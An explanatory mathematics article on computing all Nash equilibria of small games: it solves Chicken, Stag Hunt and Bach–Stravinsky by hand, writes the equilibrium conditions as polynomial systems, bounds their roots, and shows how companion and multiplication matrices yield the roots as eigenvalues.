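# Finding all Nash equilibria of small two-player games with eigenvectors and polynomial systems, and why some methods return only one

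## What is a Nash equilibrium, and why do small games often have three?

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player in a game where no player can gain by changing only their own. John Nash showed in the early 1950s that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, if players can choose their actions at random. Economists, biologists and computer scientists have since used the concept to predict what self-interested parties will do when the best choice for each depends on what the others choose.

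Nash's theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium, but a game may have several, and most algorithms stop once they have found one. Gemp (2024), in *Nash Equilibria via Stochastic Eigendecomposition*, instead rewrote the equilibrium conditions as polynomial equations and used eigenvectors to compute all the solutions together. Gemp tried the method on Chicken, Stag Hunt and Bach–Stravinsky, three classic games that are small enough to solve by hand and have exactly three equilibria each.

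### The basic terms

A two-player game consists of two payoff matrices of the same shape, *A* for player 1 and *B* for player 2. Player 1 picks a row and player 2 picks a column, at the same moment, and each receives the entry of their own matrix where the row and column cross. In Stag Hunt, two hunters each decide whether to go after a stag, which takes both of them, or a hare, which either can catch alone. With Gemp's payoffs, player 1's first in each cell, the game is:

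| | Player 2: stag | Player 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: stag** | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.01, 0.67 |
| **Player 1: hare** | 0.67, 0.01 | 0.67, 0.67 |

The payoffs lie between 0.01 and 1 because Gemp's method needs them to be positive and no larger than 1. Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the equilibria, so any game can be rescaled to fit this range.

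A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, such as "stag with probability 0.9, hare with probability 0.1", written (0.9, 0.1). Its support is the set of actions with positive probability, here both. A pure strategy puts all its probability on one action, so its support has a single member. Players who randomise care about their expected payoff. If player 1 uses the probabilities *x* and player 2 the probabilities *y*, player 1's expected payoff is the sum of *x*ᵢ(*Ay*)ᵢ over the rows *i*, where (*Ay*)ᵢ is row *i*'s average payoff against *y*.

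A best response is a strategy that earns a player as much as possible against a given strategy of the opponent. Against a partner who hunts stag with probability 0.9, hunting stag earns 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.901 and hunting hare earns 0.67, so the best response is stag. Against a partner who hunts stag with probability 0.5, hunting stag earns only 0.505, so the best response is hare. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. Both players hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium because each earns 1.0 and would earn only 0.67 by switching to hare.

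Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. Each player's possible gain is the best payoff available against the opponent's strategy minus what the player actually earns, and the exploitability is the larger of the two gains. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. If both hunters toss a fair coin, each earns the average of 0.505 and 0.67, which is 0.5875. Each could earn 0.67 by always taking the hare, so the exploitability is 0.0825.

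### The best-response condition

A mixed strategy is a best response if and only if every action in its support earns the maximum payoff that any single action can earn. *A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel, 2024) traces this result to Nash's 1951 paper. We can therefore check whether a pair of strategies is an equilibrium by comparing the payoffs of finitely many actions, even though each player has infinitely many mixed strategies to deviate to.

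The proof takes a few lines, and von Stengel (2021), in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*, gives it in this form. Let *u* be the largest of the numbers (*Ay*)ᵢ. Since player 1's probabilities add up to 1, the expected payoff equals

*u* − Σᵢ *x*ᵢ (*u* − (*Ay*)ᵢ).

Both factors in each term of the sum are nonnegative, so the payoff never exceeds *u*. It equals *u* only when every term is zero, which means that (*Ay*)ᵢ = *u* for every row with *x*ᵢ > 0. Player 1 can always get *u* by playing a best row with probability 1, so a strategy is a best response only if its payoff is *u*. The same argument applied to columns covers player 2. The subtracted sum is also the amount player 1 could gain by deviating, which is used to compute the exploitability.

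Mixing never earns a player more than the best pure action would. A player mixes in equilibrium only when the opponent's probabilities make several actions equally good. To find a mixed equilibrium, one picks the supports, sets each player's payoffs equal across the actions in their support, and solves for the opponent's probabilities.

The actions a player mixes must have equal payoffs, and no other action can pay more. Von Stengel gives an example in which player 1 has three rows, paying (3, 3), (2, 5) and (0, 6) against player 2's two columns. If player 2 plays each column half the time, the top and bottom rows both earn 3, but the middle row earns 3.5, so no equilibrium has player 1 mixing only the top and bottom rows. This problem cannot arise when each player has two actions, because a player who mixes is already using both.

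### Three games solved by hand

In all three of Gemp's games, each pure strategy has a single best response, so if one player plays a pure strategy in equilibrium, the other must too. This leaves five candidate equilibria to check: the four cells of the payoff table and one pair of strategies in which both players mix.

In Stag Hunt, (stag, stag) and (hare, hare) are equilibria. A hunter who switches to stag from (hare, hare) drops from 0.67 to 0.01. The two outcomes in which the hunters choose differently are not equilibria, because the one hunting stag alone would do better by switching to hare. For the mixed equilibrium, let *q* be the probability that player 2 hunts stag. Player 1 is indifferent when *q* + 0.01(1 − *q*) = 0.67, which gives 0.99*q* = 0.66 and *q* = 2/3. The game is symmetric, so player 1 also hunts stag with probability 2/3.

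In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other. Each can swerve or go straight, and the worst outcome by far is that neither swerves.

| | Player 2: swerve | Player 2: straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: swerve** | 0.7527, 0.7527 | 0.505, 1.0 |
| **Player 1: straight** | 1.0, 0.505 | 0.01, 0.01 |

Here the pure equilibria are the cells in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. When both swerve, either would gain 0.2473 by going straight, and when both go straight, either would gain 0.495 by swerving. If player 2 swerves with probability *q*, player 1 is indifferent when 0.7527*q* + 0.505(1 − *q*) = *q* + 0.01(1 − *q*). This simplifies to 0.495(1 − *q*) = 0.2473*q*, so *q* = 0.495/0.7423, or about 0.667. By symmetry, player 1 swerves with the same probability.

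In Bach–Stravinsky, better known as the Battle of the Sexes, two people want to go to a concert together. Player 1 prefers Bach and player 2 prefers Stravinsky, and going alone is worth almost nothing to either.

| | Player 2: Bach | Player 2: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Bach** | 1.0, 0.67 | 0.01, 0.01 |
| **Player 1: Stravinsky** | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.67, 1.0 |

Both players attending the same concert is an equilibrium, whichever concert it is. In the mixed equilibrium, each player must be indifferent between the two concerts. If player 2 chooses Bach with probability *q*, player 1 is indifferent when *q* + 0.01(1 − *q*) = 0.01*q* + 0.67(1 − *q*), so 0.99*q* = 0.66(1 − *q*) and *q* = 0.4. If player 1 chooses Bach with probability *p*, player 2 is indifferent when 0.66*p* = 0.99(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.6. Player 1 plays (0.6, 0.4) and player 2 plays (0.4, 0.6).

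The bottom-right cell of this table gives player 2 a payoff of 1.0, where Gemp's text has 0.67, apparently a misprint. Gemp's own table of results lists an equilibrium in which player 1 chooses Bach with probability 0.544 and player 2 with probability 0.456. That equilibrium belongs to a modified game, in which players receive a bonus for spreading their probability evenly, but it is still inconsistent with the printed payoff. If player 1 chooses Bach with probability 0.544, player 2's expected payoff in the printed matrix is about 0.369 for Bach and 0.311 for Stravinsky, and no bonus for spreading probability evenly would lead a player to put less than half on the action with the higher payoff. With 1.0 in the corner, the payoff for Stravinsky rises to 0.461, and the two players' strategies mirror each other, as the listed figures do. The usual textbook payoffs also support 1.0. *Equilibrium-Invariant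 Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (Marris, Gemp and Piliouras, 2023) gives them as 3 and 2 for Bach together, 2 and 3 for Stravinsky together, and 0 otherwise; rescaling them so that 0 becomes 0.01 and 3 becomes 1 turns 2 into 0.67. If the printed entry were correct, player 1's mixed strategy would change to (0.5, 0.5) and player 2's would stay the same, since each player's probabilities depend on the other's payoffs.

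The nine equilibria, with their expected payoffs, are:

| Game | Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | straight | swerve | 1.0, 0.505 |
| | swerve | straight | 0.505, 1.0 |
| | swerve with probability 0.667 | swerve with probability 0.667 | 0.670, 0.670 |
| Stag Hunt | stag | stag | 1.0, 1.0 |
| | hare | hare | 0.67, 0.67 |
| | stag with probability 2/3 | stag with probability 2/3 | 0.67, 0.67 |
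| Bach–Stravinsky | Bach | Bach | 1.0, 0.67 |
| | Stravinsky | Stravinsky | 0.67, 1.0 |
| | Bach with probability 0.6 | Bach with probability 0.4 | 0.406, 0.406 |

### Why three, and how often

The advantage of one action over the other is a linear function of the opponent's probability. In all three games, each player's best action depends on what the opponent does, so this advantage changes sign as the probability goes from 0 to 1. Because the function is linear, it crosses zero exactly once, so each player has exactly one probability that makes the other indifferent. Together, these two probabilities form the mixed equilibrium. In the pure equilibria, each probability is 0 or 1, and each player's action is the best response to the other's.

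A game can have only one equilibrium even when each player's best action depends on what the other does. In Matching Pennies, one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ, so in every cell one of them would gain by switching, and the only equilibrium is mixed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player has one action that is better whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is pure.

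*A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) sorts all two-player, two-action games by four comparisons, two for each player: which action is better against the opponent's first action, and which is better against the second. The comparisons can come out in sixteen ways. Two of these produce three equilibria, one covering Stag Hunt and Bach–Stravinsky and the other covering Chicken. The other fourteen produce one. When Marris and colleagues sample two-action games uniformly, in a representation that removes changes of payoff scale, the class containing all three of Gemp's games has the same share, 1/8. Three equilibria are therefore typical of the famous games about coordination and standoff, but fairly uncommon among random two-action games.

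### Nondegenerate games have an odd number

One and three are both odd, and nondegenerate two-player games have an odd number of equilibria even with more than two actions per player. A game is nondegenerate if no mixed strategy has more pure best responses than actions in its support. In particular, each pure strategy must have only one pure best response. Payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy this condition with probability 1. A game is degenerate only if its payoffs coincide in some way, most simply when two actions tie as best responses to the same opposing action. The repeated 0.67 in Stag Hunt is not such a tie, because player 1 compares payoffs within a column, not along a row.

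Small changes to Stag Hunt show what can happen without the condition. If player 1's payoff for taking a hare while player 2 hunts stag rises from 0.67 to 1.0, player 1 is indifferent between stag and hare whenever player 2 hunts stag. Hunting stag is a best response for player 2 as long as player 1 does so with probability at least 2/3. Every probability from 2/3 to 1 gives an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If player 2's payoff is also raised this way, the game has exactly two equilibria, (stag, stag) and (hare, hare).

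Von Stengel proves that every nondegenerate game has an odd number of equilibria, using an algorithm that Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published in 1964. Once one action of either player is chosen, the strategy pairs that meet the best-response condition for every action except possibly that one form paths (and perhaps closed loops, which have no ends). The ends of the paths are the Nash equilibria and one artificial starting point, where nobody plays anything. Every path has two ends, so the total is even, and removing the artificial point leaves an odd number. *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* (Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel, 2026) gives the maximum for a nondegenerate game with two rows and *n* columns as *n* + 1 when *n* is even and *n* when it is odd. Such a game with two actions per player therefore has at most three equilibria, though larger games can have far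 more.

A nondegenerate game has an odd number of equilibria, so a program that reports two has missed at least one. An odd count can still be incomplete. For example, a program that reported only one equilibrium for any of Gemp's three games would have missed others.

### Why one equilibrium may not be enough

Missing some of the equilibria matters more when they differ more, and in these games they differ a good deal. If software returned only the mixed equilibrium of Bach–Stravinsky, an analyst would predict that the players go to different concerts 52% of the time and earn 0.406 each on average. In either pure equilibrium they attend the same concert, and even the less favoured player gets 0.67. In Chicken, the drivers collide in about one encounter in nine in the mixed equilibrium and never in either pure equilibrium.

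The equilibria also differ in risk. In Stag Hunt, hunting stag together gives the highest payoff, but a hunter who goes for stag alone gets 0.01, while hunting hare yields 0.67 whatever the partner does. Hunting stag is the better choice only for a hunter who thinks the partner will do the same with probability above 2/3. Someone advising the hunters would want to know that both pure equilibria exist, and how much the hunters must trust each other to choose the better one.

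A list of equilibria does not show which one people will play. The physics paper *Entropy and typical properties of Nash equilibria in two-player games* presents this as a serious drawback in a theory meant to predict behaviour, and Marris and colleagues note that there is no clear general rule for choosing the best equilibrium. Zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, do not have this problem, because if each player follows a different equilibrium, the resulting pair of strategies is still an equilibrium. This is not true of Chicken. If each driver plays their part in the equilibrium they like best, both go straight, and each receives 0.01.

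## How do the equilibrium conditions become polynomial equations?

In equilibrium, every action a player has is either unplayed or earns the maximum. This turns into an equation because a product of two numbers is zero exactly when at least one of them is zero. Let *u* be player 1's payoff. Row *i* has probability *x*ᵢ and falls short of *u* by *u* − (*Ay*)ᵢ, so the row is unplayed or earns *u* exactly when

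*x*ᵢ (*u* − (*Ay*)ᵢ) = 0.

Player 2's equation for column *j* is *y*ⱼ (*v* − (*xB*)ⱼ) = 0, where *v* is player 2's payoff and (*xB*)ⱼ is the column's average payoff against *x*. Each player's probabilities must also add up to 1. These conditions form a system of polynomial equations, one for each action and one for each player. A game with two actions per player has six equations in six unknowns (four probabilities and two payoffs).

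Every equilibrium solves the system, but some solutions are not equilibria. The equation for an unplayed row holds even if that row would give a higher payoff than *u*, and the equations allow negative "probabilities". After solving the system, we therefore have to check two sets of inequalities: no probability is negative, and no action gives a higher payoff than the player's payoff in the solution. In the chapter *Polynomial Systems in Economics*, Sturmfels (2002) shows that the equilibria are exactly the solutions that satisfy both sets, for any number of players.

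*Finding All Nash Equilibria of a Finite Game Using Polynomial Algebra* (Datta, 2006) sets up the same conditions a little differently. Each action has a second unknown, its slack, which is the amount by which the action's payoff falls short of the player's payoff. One group of equations makes payoff plus slack equal across all of a player's actions, and another makes probability times slack zero. The system is larger, with eight equations in eight unknowns when each player has two actions, but the check afterwards is simpler because it only requires that no unknown be negative.

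Datta also shows how to avoid the inequalities by writing every probability and every slack as the square of a new unknown. Squares of real numbers are never negative, so every real solution is an equilibrium. But each new unknown can be the positive or the negative square root, so the same equilibrium appears more than once. In a game with four actions in all, an equilibrium can appear up to 16 times, and the three equilibria of Stag Hunt would appear as 48 real solutions.

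### Stag Hunt in full

In Stag Hunt one number describes each hunter's strategy. Let *x* be the probability that player 1 hunts stag and *y* the probability that player 2 does. Hunting stag pays player 1 0.01 + 0.99*y* and hunting hare pays 0.67, so the two equations for player 1 are

*x*(*u* − 0.01 − 0.99*y*) = 0 and (1 − *x*)(*u* − 0.67) = 0.

Adding them gives *u* = *x*(0.01 + 0.99*y*) + 0.67(1 − *x*), which is player 1's expected payoff. Once we substitute this for *u*, both equations reduce to *x*(1 − *x*)(0.99*y* − 0.66) = 0. Dividing by 0.33, and doing the same for player 2, leaves two equations in two unknowns:

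*x*(1 − *x*)(3*y* − 2) = 0

*y*(1 − *y*)(3*x* − 2) = 0.

The first equation holds if player 1 always hunts hare (*x* = 0), if player 1 always hunts stag (*x* = 1), or if player 2's probability makes player 1 indifferent (*y* = 2/3). The second has the same three cases with the players exchanged.

A root of a system is a real or complex solution of all its equations. When a system has as many equations as unknowns and finitely many roots, Bézout's theorem gives the number of roots as the product of the equations' degrees. An equation's degree is the largest number of unknowns multiplied together in any one term. Both Stag Hunt equations have degree 3 (the first contains *x*²*y*), so the system has nine roots. This count includes complex roots, counts each repeated root as many times as it repeats, and includes roots at infinity, which don't correspond to any finite values of *x* and *y*.

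The first equation holds along three lines in the plane, *x* = 0, *x* = 1 and *y* = 2/3, and the second along *y* = 0, *y* = 1 and *x* = 2/3. Each of the nine roots comes from a pair of lines, one from each equation, and lies where they meet. Five pairs meet at ordinary points: the four corners of the unit square and (2/3, 2/3). The other four pairs are parallel, such as *x* = 0 and *x* = 2/3, so they meet only at infinity.

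We still have to check the inequalities at the five finite roots. For each hunter, the table compares the payoff at the root with the payoff after switching to the other action. At the mixed root, it compares the payoff with what the hunter would get by switching to either action.

| Root (*x*, *y*) | Player 1's payoff | Player 1 after switching | Player 2's payoff | Player 2 after switching | Equilibrium? |
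|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.0 | 0.67 | 1.0 | 0.67 | yes |
| (0, 0) | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.01 | yes |
| (2/3, 2/3) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | yes |
| (1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.0 | no |
| (0, 1) | 0.67 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.67 | no |

The roots (1, 0) and (0, 1) are not equilibria, which leaves the three equilibria found by hand. At each of these two roots, the most a player can gain by switching strategies is 0.66, which is the exploitability of that pair of strategies.

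Sturmfels finds the same pattern in a simpler game, in which both players receive 1 if their choices agree and 0 otherwise. A computer algebra program returns five roots. The two where the players choose differently are not equilibria. The other three are the two pure equilibria and the one in which both players toss a fair coin.

Bézout's count applies only when the number of roots is finite, and a degenerate game can have infinitely many. Suppose player 1's payoff for taking a hare while player 2 hunts stag rises to 1.0, as in the earlier example with infinitely many equilibria. The first equation becomes *x*(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) = 0, which shares the factor 1 − *y* with the second. Every point on the line *y* = 1 is now a root, but only the points from *x* = 2/3 to *x* = 1 also satisfy the inequalities.

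### With two players, fixed supports give linear equations

Choosing one line from each Stag Hunt equation means choosing a support for each hunter. On the line *x* = 0 player 1 plays only hare, and on *y* = 2/3 player 1 can mix. Each hunter has three possible supports (stag, hare or both), so there are nine pairs of supports, one for each pair of lines. In the four parallel pairs, one hunter mixes and the other doesn't. These pairs have no solution, because a hunter facing a pure strategy in this game is never indifferent between stag and hare.

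The same thing happens in every two-player game. Each product has two factors, *x*ᵢ and *u* − (*Ay*)ᵢ, both linear in the unknowns. Once we choose which factor is zero in each product, only linear equations are left. Sturmfels describes the two-player problem as a choice among many systems of linear equations.

For two actions each, Datta writes out the solution in general. If player 1's payoffs are *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, player 1 is indifferent when player 2's probability for the second column, *y*₂, satisfies

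(*a* − *b* − *c* + *d*) *y*₂ = *a* − *c*.

In Stag Hunt this reads 0.99*y*₂ = 0.33, so player 2 takes the hare with probability 1/3, as before.

With more actions, one picks the supports, solves for equal payoffs in the same way, and checks that no probability is negative and no action outside the supports has a higher payoff. In von Stengel's three-row game, described earlier, mixing only the top and bottom rows fails both checks. Player 2 is indifferent between the columns only if the two rows have "probabilities" 2 and −1, and player 1 is indifferent between the two rows only when the unused middle row has a higher payoff than either.

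If a system of linear equations with rational coefficients has a unique solution, that solution is rational. A nondegenerate two-player game with rational payoffs therefore has only rational equilibria, and a computer can find them in exact arithmetic.

### With three players, unknowns multiply each other

When a player has two opponents, the payoff of each action depends on what both of them do, and the chance of any combination of their actions is a product of two probabilities. Sturmfels calls the players Adam, Bob and Carl. If each has two actions and they choose the first with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, Adam is indifferent when

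λ₀*bc* + λ₁*b* + λ₂*c* + λ₃ = 0,

where the four λs are sums and differences of Adam's payoffs. Bob's equation contains the product *ac* and Carl's the product *ab*. Fixing the supports makes these equations linear only if at least one of the three plays a pure strategy, because that player's probability is then 0 or 1.

Sturmfels solves one such game completely. The system has 16 roots, all real. Eight are the pure profiles, six have two players mixing while the third plays a pure strategy, and two have all three mixing. Five of the 16 roots are equilibria, and the other eleven are not. For example, one root gives Adam a "probability" of 4. Another has valid probabilities, but Carl earns about 3.11 when he could earn 7.67 from the action he doesn't play.

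In two of those five, all three players mix, and their probabilities are irrational even though the payoffs are whole numbers. Carl's probabilities in these two are the roots of 208*c*² − 322*c* + 123 = 0, about 0.686 and 0.862. Nash's 1951 paper contains another example of irrational probabilities, a simplified three-player poker game. In equilibrium, the first player opens the betting on a high card with probability (21 − √321)/10, or about 0.31.

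The equations can become almost arbitrarily complicated. Sturmfels reports a theorem by Ruchira Datta that the real solutions of any polynomial system can be reproduced as the set of fully mixed equilibria of some three-player game. An equilibrium is fully mixed if every player plays every action with positive probability. Three-player games therefore require general methods for solving polynomial systems, whereas for two-player games these methods are one option among several.

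### How many fully mixed equilibria can there be?

Sturmfels points out that algorithms that converge to a single equilibrium give no information about how many others exist. The solutions of the polynomial system include all the equilibria, and the form of its equations gives an upper bound on their number without solving the system.

The limit is easiest to see for fully mixed equilibria. No probability is zero, so every factor *x*ᵢ can be dropped and only the indifference equations remain. For three players with two actions each, Datta builds a special game whose equations factor. With *p*, *q* and *r* for the three players' probabilities, they are:

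- player 1: (*q* − 1)(*r* − 1) = 0
- player 2: (2*p* − 1)(2*r* − 1) = 0
- player 3: (4*p* − 1)(4*q* − 1) = 0

To solve the system, we set one factor in each equation to zero, which fixes the value of one unknown. Two equations can't fix the same unknown because they would give it different values. For example, the first would give *r* = 1 and the second *r* = 1/2. Each player's equation must therefore fix a different unknown, which can't be the player's own because that doesn't appear in the equation. Only two assignments meet these conditions, and they give the solutions (*p*, *q*, *r*) = (1/4, 1, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/4, 1).

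The equations of most games don't factor, but a theorem of Bernstein and Kouchnirenko extends the count to them. For almost all choices of coefficients, systems with the same pattern of terms have the same number of complex roots with no coordinate equal to zero. For almost every game of this size, the equations for all three players mixing therefore have two such roots, so the game has at most two fully mixed equilibria.

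With *N* players and two actions each, the assignments are the derangements of *N* objects: the ways to rearrange them so that none stays in its place. Their number is the maximum number of isolated fully mixed equilibria:

| Players | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of fully mixed equilibria | 1 | 2 | 9 | 44 | 265 |

The list starts at two players because a single object has no derangement. This matches the game theory, since a single player whose actions all have different payoffs never mixes them.

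McKelvey and McLennan (1997), in *The Maximal Number of Regular Totally Mixed Nash Equilibria*, proved the result for any number of actions. A player with *d* actions has *d* − 1 free probabilities, since the last follows from the others. The maximum number of these equilibria is the number of ways to distribute all the free probabilities among the players so that each player receives as many as they started with, but none of their own. For three players with three actions each, the maximum is ten. McKelvey and McLennan also showed how to construct games that reach the maximum, so the bound cannot be lowered. The *GameTheory* package for the computer algebra system Macaulay2 computes the bound for games of any size.

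In a two-player game, each player can be assigned only the other's free probabilities. This is possible only if both players have the same number of actions, and then in just one way. So, by the rule, a nondegenerate two-player game has at most one fully mixed equilibrium, and none if one player has more actions than the other.

A game can have many more equilibria in total, because each choice of supports may have its own. *Computing equilibria in games with three or more players* (Turocy, 2016) uses a game with three players and two actions per player. That game has nine equilibria, the most possible at that size if all are isolated, and only two are fully mixed.

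For two players, the total depends on how many pairs of supports can yield equilibria in the same game, which the algebra doesn't determine. If both players receive 1 for choosing the same one of *d* actions and 0 otherwise, the game has 2ᵈ − 1 equilibria, one for each nonempty set of actions, with both players mixing evenly over that set. *Maximal number of mixed Nash equilibria in generic games* (2024) gives the known maxima for one to four actions per player as 1, 3, 7 and 15, which fit this formula. Quint and Shubik conjectured that 2ᵈ − 1 is the maximum for every *d*, but one game with six actions per player has at least 75 equilibria, more than the formula's 63.

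A bound on the number of roots is also useful for checking a solver. Portakal's *Polynomial systems arising from Nash equilibria* solves a game with three players and three actions each, written as 12 equations in 12 unknowns, looking only for roots that are nonzero in every coordinate. The software finds ten, the maximum possible, so the output includes every fully mixed equilibrium. Only two of the ten roots are real. One gives a player a probability of about −25, so it is not an equilibrium, and the other is the game's only fully mixed equilibrium.

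### Most roots may be useless

The number of roots can be a poor guide to the number of equilibria. Sturmfels gives an example with eight players at the corners of a cube, each with two actions and affected only by their three neighbours. All eight equations have degree 3, so Bézout's count is 3⁸ = 6,561. A count that considers which unknowns appear in each equation gives 81, and the solver PHCpack finds exactly 81 roots. Of these, 49 are real, but 33 of those have a negative coordinate, which leaves 16 fully mixed equilibria.

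Each equation in this game is a product of three factors minus 0.1. If we delete the 0.1, the equations factor, and all 81 roots become fully mixed equilibria. This small change in the payoffs multiplies the number of such equilibria by five without changing the number of complex roots. The algebra gives a reliable upper limit on the number of equilibria of this kind, but to find the actual number we have to compute the roots and check them.

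According to Gemp, the drawback of the earlier polynomial formulations is that a solver may spend much of its computation on roots that fail the inequalities. The games above show how large that share can be.

| Game | Roots computed | Equilibria among them |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 5 | 3 |
| Three players, two actions each (Sturmfels) | 16 | 5 |
| Three players, three actions each, fully mixed only (Portakal) | 10 | 1 |
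| Eight players on a cube, fully mixed only (Sturmfels) | 81 | 16 |

In larger two-player games, too, most roots are not equilibria. With typical payoffs, each pair of equal-sized supports gives one finite root, and pairs of unequal size give none. A game with two actions per player therefore has 4 + 1 = 5 roots, as in Stag Hunt. With four actions each, there are 16 + 36 + 16 + 1 = 69 roots, and at most 15 can be equilibria.

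Checking a root takes only a few comparisons of payoffs. Most of the work is in computing roots that turn out to be useless, which matters most for methods that compute all the roots together, as eigenvector methods do. Gemp addresses this by changing the game slightly, adding an entropy bonus that keeps every probability above zero. Every action is then played, so there are no payoff inequalities to check, and a root only has to be real and nonnegative.

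## How can eigenvectors solve a system of polynomial equations?

An eigenvector of a square matrix *M* is a nonzero vector *v* that *M* only rescales, so *Mv* = λ*v* for some number λ, called its eigenvalue. An *n* × *n* matrix has *n* eigenvalues, counting repeats, and some may be complex. Standard software can compute them all. To solve a polynomial system this way, we need to use the equations' coefficients to build a matrix whose eigenvalues and eigenvectors contain the roots.

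### One unknown

Suppose both hunters in Stag Hunt use the same probability *x* of hunting stag. The two equations for the game then become the same one, *x*(1 − *x*)(3*x* − 2) = 0. Multiplying out and dividing by −3 gives

*x*³ − (5/3)*x*² + (2/3)*x* = 0.

Its roots are 0, 2/3 and 1, which are the game's three equilibria. At each root, *x*³ equals (5/3)*x*² − (2/3)*x*. If we multiply 1, *x* and *x*² by *x*, we therefore get *x*, *x*² and a combination of the two, with no need for a higher power. The coefficients of these three results form the rows of a matrix:

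| | 1 | *x* | *x*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* · 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *x* · *x* | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *x* · *x*² | 0 | −2/3 | 5/3 |

This is the polynomial's companion matrix. If *x* is a root, the matrix turns the vector (1, *x*, *x*²) into (*x*, *x*², *x*³), which is *x* times the original vector. Every root is therefore an eigenvalue. For example, the root 2/3 gives the vector (1, 2/3, 4/9), and multiplying the bottom row by this vector gives −(2/3)(2/3) + (5/3)(4/9) = 8/27, which is 2/3 of 4/9. A 3×3 matrix has at most three eigenvalues, so 0, 2/3 and 1 are the only ones.

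The eigenvectors contain the roots too. Software may return an eigenvector at any scale, such as (9, 6, 4) for the root 2/3. Dividing by the first entry gives (1, 2/3, 4/9), and the second entry is the root.

### Two unknowns

The companion matrix represents the operation "multiply by *x*". Parkinson, Ringer and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Normal-Form Algorithms for Solving Systems of Polynomial Equations*, use this description to extend the method to several unknowns. Let *f* and *g* stand for the left-hand sides of the Stag Hunt equations:

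*f* = *x*(1 − *x*)(3*y* − 2)

*g* = *y*(1 − *y*)(3*x* − 2).

The system has five finite roots: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2/3, 2/3). In place of the powers 1, *x* and *x*², we now use monomials, which are products of powers of the unknowns. We treat two polynomials as equal if they differ by a multiple of *f* plus a multiple of *g*, since *f* and *g* are zero at every root. In this sense, every polynomial equals exactly one linear combination of 1, *x*, *y*, *xy* and *x*², so there are as many monomials in the list as finite roots.

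Multiplying the list by *x* gives *x*, *x*², *xy*, *x*²*y* and *x*³. The first three are already in the list. The equation *f* = 0, multiplied out and rearranged, gives

*x*²*y* = *xy* + (2/3)*x*² − (2/3)*x*.

For *x*³ we need both equations. One can check by multiplying out that

9*x*(1 − *x*)*g* + (3*x* − 2)(3*y* − 1)*f* = 2*x*(1 − *x*)(3*x* − 2).

The left side is zero at every root, so the right side is too. This is the cubic from the one-variable case, and again *x*³ = (5/3)*x*² − (2/3)*x*. The matrix of "multiply by *x*" is then:

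| | 1 | *x* | *y* | *xy* | *x*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* · 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *x* · *x* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *x* · *y* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *x* · *xy* | 0 | −2/3 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| *x* · *x*² | 0 | −2/3 | 0 | 0 | 5/3 |

At any root, this matrix multiplies the vector (1, *x*, *y*, *xy*, *x*²) by *x*, so the vector is an eigenvector with eigenvalue *x*. The five roots give five linearly independent eigenvectors, so the matrix's only eigenvalues are the *x*-coordinates of the roots: 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2/3.

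We can build a matrix like this for multiplication by any polynomial *h*. If the system has finitely many roots, the eigenvalues are the values of *h* at those roots. In *Stickelberger and the Eigenvalue Theorem*, Cox (2020) traces how several mathematicians arrived at this result. Daniel Lazard used multiplication by a polynomial to solve systems in 1981, and Winfried Auzinger and Hans Stetter brought in eigenvalues and eigenvectors in 1988. Some later papers credit the theorem to Ludwig Stickelberger, whose 1897 paper is about number fields. That paper contains a formula for the sum of the eigenvalues of a multiplication matrix, and Cox shows that a general version of this formula implies the eigenvalue theorem for ordinary numbers.

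### When two roots share a coordinate

The "multiply by *x*" matrix has repeated eigenvalues, so software may not return the eigenvectors that give the roots. The roots (1, 0) and (1, 1) both have *x* = 1, and their eigenvectors are (1, 1, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Any combination of two eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue is also an eigenvector, so software may return combinations instead of these two. Their average, for example, is (1, 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1), which gives *x* = 1 and *y* = 1/2. The remaining entries match these values, since *xy* = 1/2 and *x*² = 1, but (1, 1/2) is not a root. Player 1 would always hunt stag while player 2 chose each action with probability 1/2, and either could gain 0.165 by switching to a better action.

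Computing the *y*-coordinates separately doesn't solve the problem, because we still can't tell which *y* belongs with which *x*. The matrix of "multiply by *y*" has the same eigenvalues, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2/3. Three possible values for each coordinate give nine candidate pairs, of which only five are roots. We could test all nine here, but the number of candidates grows quickly with the number of unknowns.

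A better solution is to multiply by a combination of the unknowns that has a different value at each root. The table shows four attempts:

| Root | *x* | *x* + *y* | *x* + 2*y* | *x* + 3*y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2/3, 2/3) | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2 | 8/3 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The polynomial *x* + *y* has the same value at the roots (1, 0) and (0, 1), and *x* + 2*y* has the same value at (2/3, 2/3) and (0, 1). *x* + 3*y* has a different value at each of the five roots.

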